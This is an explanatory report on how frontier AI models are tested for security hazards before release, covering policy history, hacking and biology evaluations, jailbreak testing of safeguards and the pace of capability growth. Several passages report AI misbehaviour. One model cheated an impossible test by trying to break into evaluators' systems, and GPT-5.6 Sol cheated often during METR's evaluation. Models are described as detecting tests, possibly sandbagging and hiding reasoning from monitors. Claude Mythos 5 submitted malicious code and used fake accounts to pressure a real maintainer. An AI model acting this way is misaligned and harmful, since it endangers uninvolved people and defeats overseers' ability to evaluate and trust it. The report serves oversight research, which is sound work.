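# Security review of frontier AI models before release: existing processes, their gaps and the pace of development

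## What pre-release security review is and how it began

Pre-release security review means examining a new AI model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. The developer, a government institute or a specialist firm may carry out the review. The practice took shape in 2023. Much of it is still voluntary, although the European Union's AI Act now imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

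The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Sixteen companies, including Amazon and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, accepted this definition. A general-purpose model can, for example, draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary two years later. Rule-makers who want a firmer definition often use the amount of computing that went into training, which is easier to measure but only loosely tied to what a model can do.

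A security hazard is an ability or behaviour of a model that could cause serious harm. President Joe Biden gave three examples in Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023): helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and escaping human control through deception. These three recur in most later schemes. They are hard to design out because they tend to be by-products of useful skills. For example, Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, attributed the hacking ability of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview to general strength in coding and reasoning.

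Biden's order classed a model as dangerous based on what it could do, even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. Testers also assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. In a capability evaluation, they switch the safeguards off, supply good tools and instructions, and see how far the model gets. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring. A model can show alarming capabilities in the first evaluation and still do acceptably in the second if its safeguards hold.

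### The stages of a release

A model goes through several stages before public release. The developer first trains it by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it can do. Developers can test snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The company's own staff then start using the model. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Even before customers have access, a thief could steal the weights, and the model could act outside its operators' control.

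A limited release to selected organisations may come next, followed by general release to the public or to any paying customer. General release is reversible for most commercial models, because they run on computers the developer controls or rents. But nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a version of Meta's Llama 2 without the safeguards was online within a day of the model's release.

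Later updates, which are easy to forget, can also make a model more capable. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Mythos Preview through two simulated networks. The model took over the first in three of ten attempts and never finished the second. A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the model, which had the same product name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts on the first network and three of ten on the second.

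A promise to test "before release" therefore means little unless it is clear which release is meant. A review that finishes just before general release comes too late to prevent problems during internal use or at a partner company, and it does not cover later versions of the model.

### Access, a say and a veto

Public debate about government testing tends to run together three quite different powers.

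With **access**, officials can examine a model, but the developer has no obligations to them afterwards. Britain chose this arrangement when it set up what was then called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as "not a regulator" and says it is not responsible for release decisions. Nor would the institute certify a system as safe, because evaluations may miss things.

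A government has **a say** when the developer must consult it or weigh its findings but still makes the decision itself. The Seoul commitments contain a weak form of this. Signatories agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", and to take input from those governments when setting the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable.

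A **veto**, which lawyers call licensing or preclearance, means that the developer may not release the model without permission. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, seemed to have this in mind on 6 May 2026, when he spoke of releasing models once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it can be sold. Less than four weeks later, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme and, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes, expressly disclaims any licensing power.

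In practice, a government that has access to a model but no veto over its release can still publish what it finds, warn the company privately, or use a power that lawmakers wrote for another purpose. The US government did the last of these in June 2026, when it used export controls to force the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 after release. Formal access without a veto may therefore give a government more influence than it appears to on paper, but a company planning a launch will find it hard to know in advance how much more.

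### Five questions for any regime

Five questions bring out most of the differences between one system of review and another.

1. **Which models are covered?** A rule can pick out models by training computation, by measured ability or by naming companies. A computing threshold is simple to apply but can miss a small, capable model. An ability threshold aims at the right thing, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies to it.
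2. **Which hazards are tested?** A clean result on hacking is no evidence about biological weapons.
3. **At what stage?** Testing can come during training, before internal use, before a limited or general release, or after an update.
4. **Who tests, and with what access?** A company checking its own model has every technical advantage and an obvious commercial interest. Outsiders may get the model without its safeguards, or only the version that customers see. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run some national-security tests, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge.
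5. **What follows from a bad result?** The answer may be a line in a report, a repair, a delay, a narrower release or a ban. It may also be nothing.

### Promises and reporting duties, 2023 to 2025

The first attempts at pre-release security review were voluntary. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

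Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out that the July promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, so they didn't cover a new model that merely matched it. Fist also wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept their word, but none existed. Scharre saw "a gaping hole" in the promise on open weights, which was that companies would release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks.

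Governments then began to build their own testing capacity. On 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives of the main Western AI companies at Bletchley Park in England. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records agreement that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that governments should ensure that external evaluations take place. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. According to the OECD, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore later set up counterparts modelled on it. In early 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

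Developers gave access more slowly than the announcements suggested. Four large developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites Politico's reporting that three of them had not done so by late April 2024. Access improved later that year, and in November the British and American institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

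Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further than a promise. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and it obliged companies to report to the Commerce Department. The five questions show both its reach and its limits:

| Question | Answer under Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Models | Until Commerce set its own criteria, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data |
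| Hazards | At first, results on biological weapons, software flaws and exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication |
| Stage | Continuous, starting with plans to train |
| Tester | The company itself |
| Bad result | The company reports it, with any measures taken in response |

The reporting duty gave the government information but no power over release. Until official testing guidance appeared, a company had to report the results of whatever relevant adversarial tests it "has conducted", so a company that had run few tests had few results to report.

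Still, the duty took effect, and in January 2024 the administration announced that it had invoked the Act. Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, as saying that regulators wanted to know systems were safe "before they're released to the public". By that autumn companies had reported their test results, training plans and large computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). A rule to make such reports quarterly had been proposed but not adopted.

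Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place and gave the Commerce Department's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for publishing the results.

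### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The company claimed in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks its researchers had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model did nearly all of this without human steering.

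In the limited release, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also provided up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

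Sceptics pointed out that a company has reasons to describe its product as astonishingly powerful. The best outside check was British. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the testers thought would take a person about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. This limitation is not especially reassuring, because many networks are poorly defended.

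Anthropic chose to hold the model back. It was discussing the model with US officials, but no US rule required it to wait. In April it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had had access to the model, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. A less cautious developer could have sold the same model to anyone, and other developers were close behind. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. On 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, it predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

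This changed minds in Washington. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. By May 2026 White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models. Some officials favoured giving the government early access to models but no power to block their release, Axios reported, citing the New York Times. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which filled some of the gaps in the earlier agreements.

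The leading developers test their own frontier models, and government testers in Britain and the United States have examined some of them before general release. Not every developer is tested, however, because no common rule binds them all and much of the outside testing covers only companies that agree to it.

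## How a model is tested for security hazards

Developers, government institutes and specialist firms all follow roughly the same steps when they test a model. They choose a threat, build tasks that represent it, elicit the model's best performance, score the runs and compare the result with a threshold. They also attack the model's safeguards, usually as a separate exercise. Every step requires judgement, and too small a budget or too few runs can make a dangerous model look harmless.

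### From a threat to a task

Testers need to specify an attacker, a target and a harm, because "hacking" is too broad to test. For example, they might test whether a criminal with little training could use the model to take over a company's network. The choice of attacker matters because a model that could teach nothing to a state intelligence service might still greatly help an amateur.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they build substitutes. The cheapest are capture-the-flag challenges, small self-contained puzzles in which the model must break into a system to read a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the text or doesn't. AISI rates the difficulty of each of its puzzles by how long a human expert would take to solve it. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Testers can then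 describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a chosen success rate. But each puzzle tests a narrow skill, while a real attack requires dozens of connected steps.

In tests of vulnerability discovery, the model receives a real program and has to find a flaw in it or turn a flaw into an exploit (a working attack). The tester then runs the exploit to see what it does. Well-known flaws are poorly suited to these tests because they may have appeared in the model's training data, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

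Cyber ranges are the tests most like a whole attack. A range is a simulated network that the model has to explore, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine to reach a goal such as control of the whole network. Ranges also allow partial scores, which can distinguish between models that would all have a pass rate of zero. For example, on The Last Ones, a 32-step range that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 completed 9.8 on the same budget.

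### Measuring help with biological weapons

Testers cannot responsibly make a pathogen to check a model's recipe, as they can run an exploit to check that it works, so much biological testing consists of difficult questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed. Models do very well on these questions. After testing more than 30 models, AISI found that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). A model that answers questions well may still fail to guide a beginner through work that requires manual skill and noticing mistakes.

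An uplift study tries to measure that practical help. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are concerned about, often novices with some scientific education, and randomly split them into two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and ordinary resources, but only one can use the model. The task is a harmless substitute for dangerous work, such as planning or carrying out a laboratory procedure that uses some of the same techniques. Experts then grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift.

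People vary far more than runs of a program do, so these studies need many participants. If 6 of 30 people succeed with the model and 3 of 30 without it, chance could easily explain the gap, even though the success rate is twice as high with the model. Choosing what the comparison group may use is also increasingly hard. If the group has only a search engine, the study measures what AI in general adds. Comparing against last year's models measures only what the new release adds, so small increases that are each acceptable could add up to a large one over several releases.

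### Getting the model to do its best

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Bringing it out, called elicitation, involves improving the instructions, supplying tools such as a command line, helping the model keep track of a long job, and letting it work for longer.

How long a model is allowed to work matters more than many testers assumed. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and usually cap the number to save money. AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' security, raised their caps well above the usual level. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate.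 AISI estimates that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a threshold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by how long the tasks take people. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon on hacking puzzles from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly reported that no model could take over the network.

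An attacker needs only money to get the same benefit. In AISI's paper on multi-step attacks, a tenfold increase in budget brought gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. A model's score is therefore a lower bound if its success rate is still rising when the test stops. On HealthBench, a medical test, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra work helps most where a model can check its own results, as in hacking, where it can see whether an exploit worked.

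### What a handful of runs can prove

Software can do much of the scoring, but a person also has to review what the model did, because models cheat. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI now uses a monitor to look for cheating and treats the monitor's count as a minimum.

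Long runs are slow and expensive, so testers often have results from only about ten. Suppose a model fails all ten. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Ten straight failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 straight failures.

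A low success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). AISI's runs on its narrow hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average, even at 50 million tokens, so ten attempts would cost around $100. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failure has no other consequences for the attacker. A defender might notice the first attempt and block the rest.

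Small samples also make comparisons between models less certain. Shah reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier one in three. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five (by Fisher's exact test). The newer checkpoint also succeeded on the second range, which makes a real improvement more likely.

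### AISI's hardest range, December 2026

In April the AI Security Institute warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it then built harder ones. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

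The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a route that its builders had left for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses, no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran three OpenAI models on it with their hacking safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

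| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took five hours, the figure in Constantin's title, and cost about $50. Both Astra models investigated the network by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this approach before in its ranges. In April the best model had failed most of its attempts at a much easier range.

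The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is just as striking but less certain than the table suggests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The Astra results are much more certain. By the same calculation as before, 12 successes in 12 runs point to a true success rate of at least 78% under these conditions.

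Some of the conditions favoured the models. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to spot an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the company would. However, they had no internet access, and the range had no cloud systems or real users, which left them less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can spread through a hardened network once inside, but weak evidence that they could get in from outside or stay hidden. AISI plans to test attacks starting inside and outside the network separately.

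### Tests that run out

AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure. AISI expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did, but two models solved it the first time it was used. AISI's narrow puzzles were already saturated, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the puzzles no longer separated them. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest puzzles, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

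A test on which models score near the maximum can hide a large difference between them. In Irregular's single-task tests of simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. Yet on Zero Energy, one of the two models succeeded every time and the other never did.

Testing can also exaggerate a model's abilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. On ExploitGym, a harder test, the model scored 42.4%. Some of the gap may come from older flaws having appeared in the model's training data, and some from the new flaws being harder to exploit. Either way, a perfect score on an old benchmark is poor evidence of how well a model can exploit the software that companies run today.

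### Comparing the result with a threshold

A test score has consequences only once someone sets a threshold for how much ability is too much. Developers write their own thresholds, and the US government keeps the one in Executive Order 14409 classified. Published thresholds are mostly written descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability as Critical, its top level, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

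Assessors must use their judgment to apply words like "many" and "hardened". After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached that level, but it is often the only honest one, because a few runs can rule out very little. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the level. Proving danger takes more testing than suspecting it, so a developer that waits for proof will tend to act late. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

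### Testing the safeguards

With the safeguards back on, testers try to get around them as a determined customer might. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to help with something it should refuse, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. Safeguards fail in a few broad ways. The model may misjudge a request that is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. It may refuse at first but comply later in a long exchange. A monitor that examines conversations one at a time may miss a plan spread over several.

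A simple measure is the share of bad requests that the model refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend on which jailbreaks the company tested, and a real attacker will keep using the ones that work. Developers therefore also use OpenAI's method of rerunning old jailbreaks on each new model to check that earlier weaknesses have not come back.

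The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to bypass will stop a casual user but not a well-funded group, so testers have to judge them against the attacker they chose at the start.

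### Why competent testers disagree

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model took over a hardened network in every run that finished, though both results could be correct.

Budgets alone can explain much of the difference. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures. Tools also matter, and AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. The two testers may also have meant different things by "hardened", and AISI's models had the accidental head start. Testers also do not always have the same version of a model. For example, AISI examined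 a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards.

There are few agreed standards for these tests, though more would help. The term "cyber range" has no fixed meaning. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of hacking tests, uses it for exercises as basic as guessing the password of a WordPress site, and several of its ranges come from public collections that could have been in a model's training data. AISI gives the time a human needs to complete The Last Ones as 14 hours in one publication and 20 in another. Some organisations report the token limits they used and others don't, so readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a low token limit.

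AISI and Irregular keep many of their tasks private because published tasks soon end up in training data, but this prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. Testers increasingly share software. AISI publishes its Inspect toolkit for running evaluations, released more of its research software in June 2026, and has agreed to work with Australia and Germany. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but it does not determine how many runs are enough or what score should cause concern.

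Testers also disagree about what a high score implies about real-world harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because GPT-5.5's users only had the model with its safeguards on, and attackers may need time to learn what a new tool can do.

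### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend rather than what it can do. OpenAI has reported the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

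A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how much to discount a good result.

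Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves in one of every ten real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of runs, or one in 250. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a clean test record could not rule it out by itself.

Test awareness is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. A model could still sandbag, or deliberately underperform. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that in late 2025 AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so unprompted. Test awareness therefore does little to weaken the alarming Zero Energy result, but it would do more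 to weaken GPT-5.6 Sol's failures if they were used as proof of safety.

Testers can look for both problems in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less complete. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified thoughts out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

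A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people uninvolved in the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but that no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

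The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to treat the situation as unreal. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More realistic tests and monitoring of models during ordinary work may help settle such questions. OpenAI already monitors its own models during training and internal use.

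## How fast models change and how long review takes

For most of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model every two to three months. A review of a few weeks can fit that schedule. Writing rules and building new tests take much longer, and models improve a great deal in the meantime.

### Releases in 2026

| Developer | Model | Date | Time since the entry above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February | – |
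| | Claude Mythos Preview (limited) | 7 April | About 2 months |
| | Claude Fable 5 | June | About 2 months |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | By October | At most 4 months |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | 1 month or more |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July | About 3 months |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 1 to 2 months |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 | February | – |
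| | Gemini 4 Argon | By October | At most 8 months |

Earlier releases were also close together. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 came only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. The date for GPT-6 Astra is when OpenAI unveiled it, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Counting smaller models and updates would shorten the intervals.

Successive models can differ greatly in capability. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests measure whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra, released within two months of it, succeeded on 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the test can still measure further improvement.

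Performance on biology tests changed much less between the next two releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology questions and lower on two other biology tests. A review schedule that is fast enough for one hazard may therefore be too slow for another.

### Measuring the pace

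The usual measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. For hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute uses an 80% success rate and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models can be compared. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of each period and calculates the doubling time from that curve.

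AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this capability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released after the estimate, did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month figure is the best published estimate for hacking, but the actual doubling time may already be shorter.

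Other measurements are fairly close. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, originally found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months using only METR's results since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested hacking separately with ten professional security experts and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

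The horizons are much less certain than the doubling times. Cotra, who works at METR, puts METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have reliable human times. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its current set that last eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for errors in the human times. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A bias that grew with task length could still distort the doubling time, for example if METR had used stronger experts on the harder tasks.

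METR released a new version of its measurements in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement.

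### How long testers get

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published an unusually exact timetable of its review of GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. The review took 18 days, but SecureBio had the updated launch candidates for only the last seven.

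SecureBio found the most important problem within four days. One of its tests asks models for help in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. OpenAI then provided a version that refused them all. With the full production safeguards on, the model had already refused every request. The short review worked well because SecureBio already had a suitable test and OpenAI still had time to change the model.

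METR found GPT-5.6 Sol harder to evaluate, even though OpenAI gave it more access than is usual in the field: to the final checkpoint, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR's estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how it detected and scored the cheating, and more days of testing alone would not have resolved this.

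Testers are also short of staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure models some time after their release and may skip some entirely. Suppose three developers each release a major model every 2.5 months and each review takes 18 days, as SecureBio's did. One team reviewing every model in turn would spend about 260 days a year on reviews, including weekends, leaving little time to build tests.

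Building tests takes longer than running them. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra then solved in as little as five hours. Building tests is also slow for METR, which concluded in February that it had to create much longer tasks because most of those behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). To measure how long a 40-hour task takes people, a tester has to pay a skilled person for a full working week, and a reliable measurement requires more than one person.

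So far, AI hasn't done much to speed up the design of evaluations. As part of its November update, METR asked models to invent new evaluations for its researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

### What a delay costs

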